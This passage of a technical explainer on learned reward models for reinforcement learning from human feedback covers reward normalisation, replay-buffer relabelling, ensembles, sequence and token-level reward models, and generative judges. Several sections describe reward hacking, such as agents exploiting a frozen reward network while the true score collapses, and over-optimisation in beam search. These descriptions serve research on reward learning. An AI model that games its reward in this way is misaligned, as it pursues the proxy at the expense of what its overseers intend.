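An agent that takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, as Deep TAMER does, avoids much of this instability. Suppose the predictions for "left" and "right" are 0.4 and 0.2. Doubling both, or adding 3 to both, leaves "left" ahead, so a drift in scale or offset does not change the agent's choice. New labels also affect its choices as soon as the network has learned from them.

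A separate policy takes longer to adjust because its value network has learned from earlier rewards. If the reward is 0.1 on every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the correct value is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. If new labels then halve the reward, the correct value falls to 5. Until further training corrects it, the value network still predicts about 10, so the agent may pass up an alternative worth 7.

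A learned reward model can be wrong in unfamiliar states, whether the agent chooses actions directly from its predictions, as Deep TAMER does, or trains a separate policy on them. Deep TAMER may choose an action because the network overestimates it, but a trainer who is watching can give the action negative feedback within seconds. A separate policy trains on a vast number of predictions that nobody checks, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards behaviour with the highest predicted reward, even when the prediction is wrong.

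These differences come from how the agent uses the predictions rather than from the shape of the network. FRESH's feedback network has one output per action, like Deep TAMER's, but its predictions serve as a bonus for training a separate Q-network, which has to relearn its values whenever the bonus changes.

### Keeping the scale steady

Comparisons do not determine the reward's offset, and they determine its scale only through how consistently people choose, so both can drift as labels arrive. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* corrects for this every 100,000 steps by normalising the predictions to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over all the clips judged so far. For example, predictions of 3, 5 and 7 become −0.06, 0 and 0.06. If further training doubles the predictions to 6, 10 and 14, normalising gives the same three rewards.

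The scale of the reward matters because the learning algorithm combines the reward with terms of a fixed size, such as the *entropy bonus*, which encourages the agent to keep its action probabilities spread out. If every reward becomes ten times larger, the bonus counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward, and the agent may stop exploring too early.

Christiano and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 0.05 for the Atari games so that they could keep the settings that work with the games' own scores. They could have changed the learning rate and the entropy bonus instead. On the robot tasks they used a standard deviation of 1, so the right value depends on the algorithm and its settings. The Atari study found its value by trial and describes it as important for stability.

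Normalising can itself change the rewards. If a better clip with a prediction of 9 is added to the original three, the mean rises from 5 to 6, and the step with a prediction of 5 now has a reward of −0.02 instead of 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, a change of that size on every step shifts values by about 2. With thousands of judged clips, each new clip has a much smaller effect, but the mean can still change a lot during training as the agent improves.

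Another option is to bound the output. In *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for learning from comparisons, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) passed each prediction through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. This stops the scores from growing without limit, even if the judge never errs. On the tasks they plotted, the learned reward followed the true reward reasonably well, though on a different scale. However, a bound does not fix the typical size of the rewards, which could be 0.01 or 0.9. Tanh is also nearly flat close to its limits, so a prediction that is wrongly at 0.99 is slow to correct.

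Regularisation is meant to keep a reward network from fitting its comparisons by relying on irrelevant details, because the policy may then seek out states that contain those details. The Atari study used Christiano and colleagues' penalty on large weights and a penalty on the square of each predicted reward, which pulls the predictions towards zero. It also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that no prediction relies on one part alone. The study does not report how much each measure contributed.

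### Recomputing old rewards

Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that limit the effect of a changing reward. A2C and TRPO are *on-policy* methods, which learn from data the current policy has just collected and then discard that data, so nearly all their rewards come from a recent version of the reward network. TRPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update. They had to adjust TRPO's entropy bonus, because a policy that moves slowly may explore too little to keep up with a changing reward.

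On-policy methods need a lot of experience because they use each step only briefly. *Off-policy* methods, such as Q-learning, store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them many times. If the buffer stores rewards, they go out of date when the reward network changes. The Atari study's buffer holds a million steps of the agent's own play, and its reward network changes every 100,000 steps. A full buffer would therefore contain rewards from about ten versions of the network, and the same move in the same state could have a reward of 0.05 in one entry and −0.05 in another.

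The Atari study avoids training on outdated rewards by leaving rewards out of the buffer. Each time the agent draws a batch of steps to learn from, the current reward network scores them. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead rewrites every reward in the buffer after each update to the reward network. With the Atari settings, the two methods take about the same amount of compute. Drawing 32 steps after every four steps of play means scoring at least 800,000 steps between reward network updates, while rewriting a full buffer means scoring a million.

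Lee and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using 1,400 comparisons, with and without rewriting the rewards. Rewriting them improved performance significantly across ten runs. The test isolates the effect of rewriting, but it covers only one task, and a program made the comparisons.

With 1,400 comparisons, the complete PEBBLE system also matched an agent trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks. A version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer on-policy algorithm fell short of its own true-reward agent, even with 2,100 comparisons. This difference between the systems is weaker evidence about stale rewards, because PEBBLE also explored before receiving any feedback and chose its comparisons differently.

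Rewriting the buffer is still common. *PRIMT* (2025) does it for robot tasks, and Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, do it for a Q-network that controls traffic lights, with a language model as the judge. Neither paper tests its system without the rewriting. Rewriting corrects only the rewards, so the value network's estimates still reflect the old rewards until it has trained on the new ones.

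### When the agent exploits the reward network

Recomputing rewards does not help if the current reward network is wrong. For example, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent repeated the same rally endlessly because its reward network had labels only from the start of training.

A reward network trained on plenty of later labels can also fail. The Atari study took the reward network from its most successful run on each game, stopped updating it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward network was still learning, even though its own was already trained at the start and never changed. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

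The reward networks in these experiments usually matched the true score closely over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25. According to the study, this short-term mismatch caused some of the exploitation. For example, suppose a reward network gives the cleaning robot a reward of 1 just before it docks instead of when it docks. The total is correct for a robot that docks normally, but a robot that repeatedly approaches the dock and backs away can collect the reward each time.

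If people are still giving feedback, they can correct such behaviour once it appears in the clips. In the original runs, the score also sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained many mistakes. These drops were temporary, and lasting exploitation appeared only when the reward network was frozen. The experiment suggests that an accurate reward network from one successful run may not be safe to reuse, because a new agent may reach states that the first agent never visited.

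Corrections can still take a while. In the runs with human judges, people labelled new clips about every 12 rounds of training, with 100,000 steps in each round. An agent could therefore play for 1.2 million steps, or about 22 hours of game time, before anyone judged what it was doing.

The number of labels to collect at each stage seems less important. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE the same total number of comparisons at a constant, falling or rising rate, and the rate made little difference on most tasks. All three schedules collected labels during training, so this does not conflict with the Pong result. Christiano and colleagues used a falling rate. They also trained the Atari reward network before the policy started learning, because the policy might learn poor behavior from an untrained reward network and be unable to unlearn it.

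Designers also have to decide how long to keep old labels. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari reward network on only the latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a run with 5,500, it no longer used the first 2,500. Dropping old labels gives more weight to the states that the agent visits now, but the network may start to give high reward to behaviour that earlier labels marked as bad. "Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" kept every label. The two studies used different learning algorithms, so comparing their results does not show whether it is better to keep or drop old labels.

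### Several predictors instead of one

The average of an ensemble's predictions may be more accurate than any one prediction. Disagreement among its members can show which clips to ask people about, and a system can also ignore predictions on which the members disagree.

Christiano and colleagues trained three separate reward networks on different random samples of the comparisons. They normalised each network's output before averaging so that a network with large numbers would not dominate. For example, if one network scores two steps at 1 and 2 while another scores them at 30 and 10, the plain averages are 15.5 and 6, and the first network's scores have little effect. After normalising, the two networks' opposing rankings cancel.

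They also used the three networks to choose comparisons. From ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, they picked those on which the networks' predictions varied most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The Atari study used a single network because it found that this method did no better than random choice and slowed down updates to the reward network. The study gives no results for an ensemble used only for averaging, so its choice of a single network is little evidence of whether averaging makes the reward more stable.

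Choosing uncertain pairs beat random choice on a harder task, the four-legged robot, in both *PEBBLE* and *B-Pref*, but *PEBBLE* reports no extra benefit on two simpler robots. Choosing the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to 50% also beat random choice in *B-Pref*. A single network can do this, so an ensemble may not be necessary for choosing pairs.

FRESH's ten heads share an encoder, which takes less computation than ten complete networks would. Xiao and colleagues tested 1, 5, 10 and 20 heads on Bowling. With one head, the agent scored below a human expert on average, and its results varied widely. Ten heads gave the highest average and the least variation. Xiao and colleagues suggest that 20 heads made training harder, while five gave a less useful measure of confidence.

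This comparison directly tests one part of the architecture, but the number of heads affected both averaging and the ability to discard uncertain predictions. With only one head, there was no disagreement between heads to measure, so that version could not withhold a bonus from an uncertain prediction. With ten heads, keeping 97% of the action predictions and 85% of the state predictions worked better than keeping all of them. At least some of the benefit may therefore come from discarding uncertain predictions rather than from averaging.

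The test also doesn't cover the changing reward, because Xiao and colleagues trained the feedback network at the start, on labels from earlier runs. In addition, the agent learned from the game's own reward. Ten is therefore a reasonable number to try, but it might not be best for another game or for a system that uses only its learned reward.

A shared encoder also limits which errors disagreement between the heads can reveal. If the encoder does not represent the ball, all ten heads may predict the same wrong reward. Separate networks could make the same mistake, but they are more likely to learn different features.

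### Combining experts when labels conflict

The members of an ordinary ensemble are all trained to predict the same reward, which becomes difficult when the labels contradict each other. In *B-Pref*, both PEBBLE and PrefPPO often did poorly when a program gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The human judges in the Atari study made mistakes an estimated 5% to 10% of the time. Adding mistakes at those rates to a program's answers had little effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

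In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that some conflicts arise because people apply different standards. One judge may care about a smooth walk and another about speed. Their reward network has shared layers that process a whole clip, followed by four *experts* that each score every step. A small *router* network takes features of the clip and produces four weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted average of the experts' scores. For example, if the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the experts score a step at 2, 0, 1 and −1, the reward is 1.4.

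Training adjusts the experts and the router together, with a penalty for relying too heavily on a few experts. Without the penalty, the router ended up using a single expert.

Yuan and colleagues compared PrefMoE with PrefMMT, which is the same network with one expert, and with two methods that score each step separately. One of these, RIME-offline, is also designed to filter out wrong labels. The table shows averages over five runs, given as percentage success rates for the robot-arm tasks and as benchmark scores for the others.

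| Tasks | People who gave labels | Separate steps | RIME-offline | One expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 100 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Mazes | 100 | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

Yuan and colleagues report the average as 84.3, although their scores for the six walking and running tasks average 83.5. The average on these tasks was 81.6 with two experts, so most of the improvement came from adding the second. But at opening a door with the robot arm, the success rate fell from 80.8% with one expert to 74.7% with four.

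Another test varied the number of people providing labels while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With labels from 10 people, a network with one expert did about as well as a network with four. With labels from 100, the four-expert network did much better, mainly because the single-expert network got worse. This supports the idea that additional experts help when judges differ. Random errors also hurt the four-expert network less. After Yuan and colleagues reversed another 30% of the choices, it kept 88% of its original score, compared with 74% for the single-expert network.

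These tests hold the data and the rest of the network fixed, so they nearly isolate the effect of the number of experts. But four experts have more weights than one, and Yuan and colleagues did not test a single expert with as many weights as the four combined.

The router also has no information about who is judging. If two people disagree about the same pair of clips, the network still gives one probability for that pair, and the loss is lowest when that probability is 50%. The experts can learn different standards for different kinds of clip, but not two people's conflicting standards for the same clip.

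PrefMoE's results concern inconsistent labels, not a changing reward. Yuan and colleagues trained the reward network once on a fixed set of comparisons, used it to score a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and then trained the policy on that data. Whether PrefMoE's experts would make training more stable when new labels arrive during training remains untested.

### Sharing layers with the policy

In the Atari study, the policy and the reward network read the same four screen images, and both had to learn to recognise objects such as balls and enemies. The policy could learn this from 50 million steps, while the reward network had at most a few thousand comparisons. Sharing the early layers, which might have reduced the number of labels needed, made training unstable. So did copying weights from the policy to the reward network. The study reports no scores for either version and does not explain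 the instability.

One likely cause is that training the policy also changes the reward. Suppose both networks share a single hidden unit, which multiplies its input by 1. The reward head multiplies the result by 0.5 and the Q-value head multiplies it by 1, so an input of 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and a Q-value of 1. If the target for the Q-value is 2, a gradient step of size 0.1 on the squared error raises the shared weight to 1.2. The predicted reward rises to 0.6 without any new feedback. The higher reward raises the next target for the Q-value, which can push the shared weight up again.

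Copying weights avoids this constant interaction but replaces the features all at once. The reward network's later layers were trained on the old features, so their predictions can change sharply.

The heads of a reward network can share an encoder, as in FRESH, without letting policy training change the bonus. Human labels train all the heads, and the Q-network has separate layers.

MR.Q, the method in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025), shares features in a more controlled way. Its encoder learns to predict the reward, the features of the next state and whether the run has ended. The value network and the policy take the encoder's features as input, but their losses do not change its weights. In the example above, the Q-value head would adjust its own weight and leave the shared weight at 1. MR.Q also updates the encoder in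 separate bursts and holds it fixed in between, so that the value network and the policy have steady inputs.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a version that removed the prediction tasks and trained the encoder with the value network's loss instead. Performance fell on all four groups of tasks. It fell by 0.78 on Atari, where 1 is human performance, by 0.56 on a group of simulated robots, where 1 is the score of a standard algorithm called TD3, and by less on the other two groups. Because this version made both changes at once, the result does not show how much of the drop came from each.

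MR.Q avoids the main difficulty with human feedback because its reward comes from the environment. Its encoder has a correct reward to predict for every step it trains on, and new judgements never change that reward. MR.Q also divides its value targets by the average size of the rewards. Removing this scaling made little difference on any group of tasks, but a learned reward whose scale drifts might need it much more.

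If people supplied the reward instead, the encoder could still learn from what happens next in the environment, but its reward target would change with every new set of labels. Blocking the value network's loss would stop the policy from altering the reward through shared layers, but the policy could still find states that the reward network scores too highly.

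## Reward networks that read whole sequences, including language models

Most of the reward networks described so far score one moment at a time, but a person's judgement can depend on the order of events. Suppose an agent should visit a key before a door. In one clip it visits the key and then the door, and in another it crosses the same squares in reverse. A network that reads only the agent's square gives both clips the same total, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. However many comparisons it trains on, it will predict a 50% chance that a person prefers the first clip.

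Adding a flag to the state that records whether the agent has the key would solve the problem, since arriving at the door with the key would then be a different state from arriving without it. But the designer has to know in advance that the key matters. The four stacked images in Christiano and colleagues' Atari network also record the past, but only about a quarter of a second of it.

### Networks with a memory

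A *recurrent network* keeps a record of earlier steps in a short list of numbers called the *hidden state*. At each step it updates the list using the current state and action, then calculates the reward from the new list. Training sets the weights for both calculations, so nobody has to specify what to record.

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on five tasks. In one, an agent earns a reward for standing on treasure only if it has already collected a key. The reward networks received the agent's position but not whether it had the key, and a program labelled each run with its true total reward. The recurrent networks were LSTMs, a common type, with a hidden state of two numbers. The table gives the mean squared error on new runs, averaged over ten repeats.

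| Network | Error in a run's total | Error in each step's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps, no memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that predicts each reward | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| LSTM that predicts each reward and also reads the current step directly | 0.39 | 0.001 |

All four networks learned from the same labels, so the fall in the first column is good evidence that memory helped. The LSTM that predicts only the total gets its step rewards by subtracting successive predictions, and these step rewards were hardly better than those from the network without memory. Since an agent learns from step rewards, the network that predicts totals best may be a poor choice for training an agent.

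The policy also needs memory, because the agent's position alone doesn't determine whether it should head for the key or the treasure. Early and colleagues therefore gave the agent both its position and the reward network's hidden state. Agents that received the true reward but no hidden state did badly.

### Preference Transformer

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) used human comparisons to train a reward network that reads the history of steps, with a Transformer in place of an LSTM. A Transformer's *attention* layers give each step a weighted average of features from other steps, with weights calculated from the features themselves. A late step can therefore use information from an early one directly, without a hidden state to carry it forward.

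The network calculates two numbers for each step. The score, r, depends on the clip up to that step, and the importance weight, w, depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1. In place of the plain sum of scores, the Bradley–Terry formula uses

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Suppose the cleaning robot spins twice and then docks. The three steps have scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 1 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so the weighted total is 0.84. If the person prefers this clip, training pushes the docking score up eight times as strongly as either spinning score. With a plain sum, training would push all three up equally.

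However, the agent's reward uses the scores without the weights. In the example, docking contributes 40 times as much as one spin to the predicted preference (0.8 against 0.02), but it earns the agent only five times as much reward. An agent could therefore learn to spin even though the network has correctly learned that people hardly care about spinning. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in reinforcement learning to future work. In their main experiments, the policy and value networks received only the current state, so the policy could not adapt to earlier events that affected its reward.

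They tested the network on fixed sets of recorded behaviour and made the 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task themselves. Each reward network then supplied the rewards for the same offline learning algorithm, IQL. The table gives averages over eight runs, as benchmark scores for the first two groups of tasks and percentage success rates for the robot arm.

| Tasks | Single steps | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
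|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The LSTM also read the history, but it did little better than the single-step network in the mazes and worse with the robot arm, so reading the history was not enough by itself. The Transformer differed from the LSTM in its layers and its importance weights, and these figures do not show which difference helped.

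The clearest case for a sequence network came from a simulated hopping robot that Kim and colleagues trained to do a double backflip using 300 comparisons. A single pose does not show how many times the robot has already flipped, and the agent trained with the single-step network never learned the double backflip.

### Later tests disagree

On ordinary benchmark tasks, the Transformer's advantage has been hard to reproduce. Hejna and Sadigh trained a carefully tuned single-step network on Kim and colleagues' comparisons. It averaged 87.8 on the hopping and walking tasks and 79.7 on the robot-arm tasks, both higher than the published Preference Transformer figures. Part of the gain may have come from training on random sections of clips, which Hejna and Sadigh consider unsuitable for networks that need the history. They did not test the mazes, where the Transformer's lead had been largest.

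*Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 crowd workers and used them to train both Transformer reward networks and networks that score single steps. Across three offline learning algorithms and three groups of tasks, the Transformer had the higher average in eight of the nine combinations. But with IQL, the algorithm Kim and colleagues had used, the maze averages were almost identical, at 56.1 for the Transformer and 55.9 for the single-step network. Yuan and colleagues later used the same crowd labels for the maze tasks, also with IQL, and found a large advantage for Transformers.

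The next table compares results on two tasks that these studies share. For Yuan and colleagues, the Transformer is the version with one expert.

| Study | Who compared the clips | Hopper, single steps | Hopper, Transformer | Large maze, single steps | Large maze, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The researchers | 11.6 | 84.5 | 24.3 | 42.4 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | The same researchers | 70.2 | – | – | – |
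| *Uni-RLHF* | Crowd workers | 87.1 | 22.7 | 49.9 | 44.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | The same crowd workers | 27.5 | 78.6 | 6.4 | 36.8 |

The single-step network scored 87.1 on Hopper in one study and 27.5 in another, although both studies used labels from the same crowd and the same learning algorithm. That gap is about as large as any between the architectures, so implementation details must matter a great deal.

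One of those details is how the network handles long runs. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that rewards from Preference Transformer led to worse and less steady results than single-step rewards. The training clips had 200 steps, but a run can have 1,000. Scoring a full run at once involves sequence positions not covered in training, while cutting it into 200-step pieces restarts the history at each cut. On one Hopper run of 712 steps, the single-step reward followed the robot's jumps, landings and final fall. The Transformer's reward barely responded to them, and for the first 600 steps it rose and fell every 200 steps.

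Kim and colleagues avoid these cuts by scoring each step from a sliding window of the most recent steps, as do Yuan and colleagues. A single-step network doesn't have this problem because it scores each step on its own, and it can also work better on simple tasks. With Yuan and colleagues' single-step network, a robot arm succeeded at closing a window 75.4% of the time, slightly more often than with either of their Transformers.

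### One score for a whole answer

When a language model writes an answer, the state already contains the history. If each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is added to the end. Alternatively, the whole answer can count as one action and the prompt as the state. In either case, the reward network has to read a long sequence, but it does not have to infer events missing from the state.

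The standard reward model takes the second view. It starts from a trained language model, which turns every token into a list of features that also depends on all the text before it. The features of the last token can therefore summarise the prompt and the complete answer. A new linear layer turns them into one score:

r(prompt, answer) = u·h

where h is the list of features for the last token and u is the layer's list of weights. Training usually applies the Bradley–Terry loss to two answers to the same prompt. Because the answer is part of the input and the output is one number, this is an action-input network.

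A network cannot have a separate output for every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. It can have one output for each token in the vocabulary, and every language model already has such a layer for predicting the next token. If h contains 4,096 numbers, that layer has about 205 million weights, compared with 4,096 for the single-score head.

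*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, points out that the language model learned its features by predicting text, whereas the new head trains them for a different task. This mismatch may make the reward model less reliable on data unlike its training examples.

In the usual training system, as *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes it, only the last token receives the reward model's single score. Every token also has a penalty that discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model, typically the model before this stage of training. If one wrong figure spoils a 300-token answer, the reward does not show where the error is.

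### Scores for parts of an answer

A *value head* helps to locate the mistake. It is a linear layer that uses the features at each token to predict the final reward from the text so far. *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that such heads usually start with untrained weights. A value head works as an observation-only network, but changes in its prediction can still score each token, as changes in utility scored the playhouse agent's moves. If the prediction falls from 0.3 to −0.5 when the wrong figure appears, that token has an estimated advantage of −0.8.

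*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) applies a similar idea to the steps of a written solution. It defines each step's Q-value as the log-odds of reaching the correct answer. If a step raises the probability of a correct answer from 50% to 80%, the Q-value rises from 0 to 1.39. This assigns credit more precisely, but it requires a final answer that somebody can mark as right or wrong.

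A token-level reward model instead gives each token a reward and is trained so that the sum predicts people's choices, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips. Because answers differ in length, adding a constant to every token's reward changes their totals by different amounts. Adding 0.01 per token adds 3 to a 300-token answer and only 1 to a 100-token answer. If the two totals were equal before, the predicted probability that a person prefers the longer answer rises from 50% to 88%. When people often choose longer answers, the network can fit many of their choices by scoring every token a little higher, without learning which tokens are good. With a single score on the last token, a constant offset cancels when two answers are compared, whatever their lengths, so this shortcut is not available, although the network can still learn to favour length through its features.

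### Reading rewards from token probabilities

A language model's output layer gives each possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues show that the logits can be read as Q-values, so a language model trained on comparisons provides a reward for each token without a separate reward network.

Let π be the trained model and π_ref the reference model, and let β set the strength of the penalty for differing from the reference. There is no discounting. For the best policy under this penalty, two equations hold:

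β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

The first is the softmax rule, with V(s) as the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The second says that the Q-value is the token's reward, plus the term from the penalty, plus the value of the longer text. Putting the second into the first gives

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left side is the token's implied reward, which anyone with both models can calculate. If β is 0.1 and training raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the implied reward is 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11. If training instead lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.02, the implied reward is −0.23.

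The right side is the true reward plus a difference in values, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Summed over a whole answer, the values cancel except for the value of the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that value, so it also cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore train the language model directly on comparisons.

Because V(s′) − V(s) depends on what the text can lead to, the implied reward resembles the advantages that AIRL's unrestricted network learned, which failed when a sofa blocked the robot's path. The risk of a similar failure is smaller in text, where adding a token always has the same result, but it could grow when a model uses a website or talks to a person, because their responses may change.

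Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts. They then altered a correct summary of a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management. The implied rewards changed mainly at the altered words, although the model had been trained only on comparisons of complete summaries. This is encouraging, but it illustrates the behaviour with a few examples and does not measure accuracy.

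Rafailov and colleagues also tested the implied reward by using it to guide *beam search*, which keeps several promising continuations at each token instead of one. Keeping five raised the summaries' win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimising the reward.

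The implied reward of preferred answers can fall even when DPO training is working. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The log ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average under the reference is −0.22. This average is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference. If the reference has already been trained on the preferred answers, DPO can therefore lower the implied rewards of both preferred and rejected answers while widening the gap between them.

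### Rewards from a model that has seen no comparisons

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token contains a reward equivalent to one learned by offline inverse reinforcement learning, with the training text as the demonstrations. *LC-ERD* (2026) recovers the token rewards as Hejna and Sadigh did, by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the Q-value, but its Q-values are the language model's logits, which are learned by predicting text instead of from human comparisons.

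With β equal to 1, the softmax rule makes each logit equal to log π(a|s) + V(s). When this reward is summed over a complete answer without discounting, the intermediate values cancel, and the total is the log-probability of the answer plus the value of the prompt. The reward therefore ranks answers to the same prompt by how likely the model is to write them, so a common misconception could outrank an unusual but correct answer.

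The individual token rewards are also partly arbitrary. Adding 5 to every logit at one point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds 5 to the next token's reward and subtracts 5 from the previous token's. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes a related argument for models fine-tuned on demonstrations. It removes the value term and measures each token's reward relative to a baseline, then uses these rewards to train the model further.

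### A single score against token probabilities

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest test of the two output designs. The study trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. They differed only in how they calculated the reward, with one using a linear head on the complete answer and the other using the reward implied by token probabilities.

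The experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three random seeds and a set of comparisons called UltraFeedback. The single-score models were generally more accurate on new UltraFeedback examples and on paraphrased or translated answers. The implied rewards did as well or better on the new subjects of mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness with paraphrases to how the two designs share weights. Suppose a model gives "great" a probability of 0.5 as the next word and "excellent" 0.3. If praise for an answer containing "great" raises its probability to 0.6, the probabilities of all other words must total 0.4. If they shrink in proportion, "excellent" falls to 0.24 and its implied reward falls too, although it means nearly the same thing. A single-score head has no separate output for each word, so praise for an answer containing "great" also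 raises the score of one containing "excellent" if the language model gives the two answers similar features.

The simulated car had the same problem with one output per action. The shared layers of a language model can counteract the effect, but the experiments suggest they often do not do so fully.

Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that implied rewards are harder to learn because the model must also learn to write good answers. They used a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve, finding a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. The implied reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the single-score model, even though the model that produced the implied reward could not write any correct routes.

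These tests measure how accurately a model ranks answers, not how well a policy learns from its reward. *AgentRM* (2025) is closer to practical use because it uses reward models to guide a language agent's search through multi-step tasks. A model trained to output an explicit reward guided the search better than an implicit reward or a language model prompted to act as judge.

### Reward models that write their verdict

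A *generative reward model* uses its ordinary output layer, with no new head, to write a verdict, sometimes after a written critique. A program then turns the verdict into a reward, which may be a number in the text or the probability of a word such as "Yes". Razin and colleagues also tested a version that uses the probability of "Yes", and found that their main conclusions about single-score models held for it.

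A single-score model can read a complete answer in one pass, while a model that writes a 500-token critique needs about 500 sequential passes. The extra computation can be useful. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) aims for reward models that improve when given more computation and that can handle one answer, two or several. According to Wu, the resulting model, DeepSeek-GRM, writes principles for judging an answer and then a critique, and the system combines the verdicts from several samples by voting. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) use another advantage of the design by training a generative reward model on large amounts of unlabelled data before fine-tuning it on labelled data.

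Large generative models do not always rank answers better than small single-score models. The *RMGAP* benchmark (2026) tests how well reward models adapt to diverse preferences. The table compares the best single-score model on this benchmark with a generative model that has about 30 times as many parameters and is given all the answers in a list.

| Measure | Single score, 8 billion parameters | Generative, 235 billion parameters |
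|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | 69.97% | 69.77% |
| Choosing the best of several answers | 49.16% | 49.27% |
| Consistency of rankings | 57.95% | 16.34% |

The single-score model and the larger generative model were equally accurate, but the generative model's rankings were far less stable. The comparison can't show whether the output design caused this difference, because the single-score model had been trained specifically as a reward model, while the generative model was a general model following a prompt.

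*RRC* (2026) reports a different result from training both kinds of model on the same comparisons. The generative models ranked answers much more accurately, but using their scores for reinforcement learning brought only marginal improvements. The paper attributes this to the models learning to compare answers, while reinforcement learning needs a score for each one.

Using a win probability as the reward can lose information about differences between good answers. Suppose the reward is the probability that an answer beats a fixed, weak one, and two good answers get 0.98 and 0.99. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would choose the second over the first 67% of the time, but the two rewards differ by only 0.01. A linear head trained on the same preferences would give the answers rewards 0.7 apart.

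Written reasoning can also make policy training less stable. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges with 4 billion parameters to train policies of the same size, then rated the policies on an Elo scale. Some judges reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

Among judges trained for the task, those that gave only a verdict produced a better policy than those that reasoned first, with a peak rating of 961 against 803. If the scale works as in chess, the better policy would win about 71% of the time. The policy trained with the reasoning judge then fell to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an ordinary reasoning model that had no training as a judge was at 542. With verdict-only judges, training the judge helped throughout, and the policy trained with the untrained version peaked at 476.

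The same study trained policies with reasoning judges saved at different stages of the judges' training. The judge that was most accurate on fixed examples did not produce the best policy, so a designer who picks a reward model by ranking accuracy alone may pick the wrong one.
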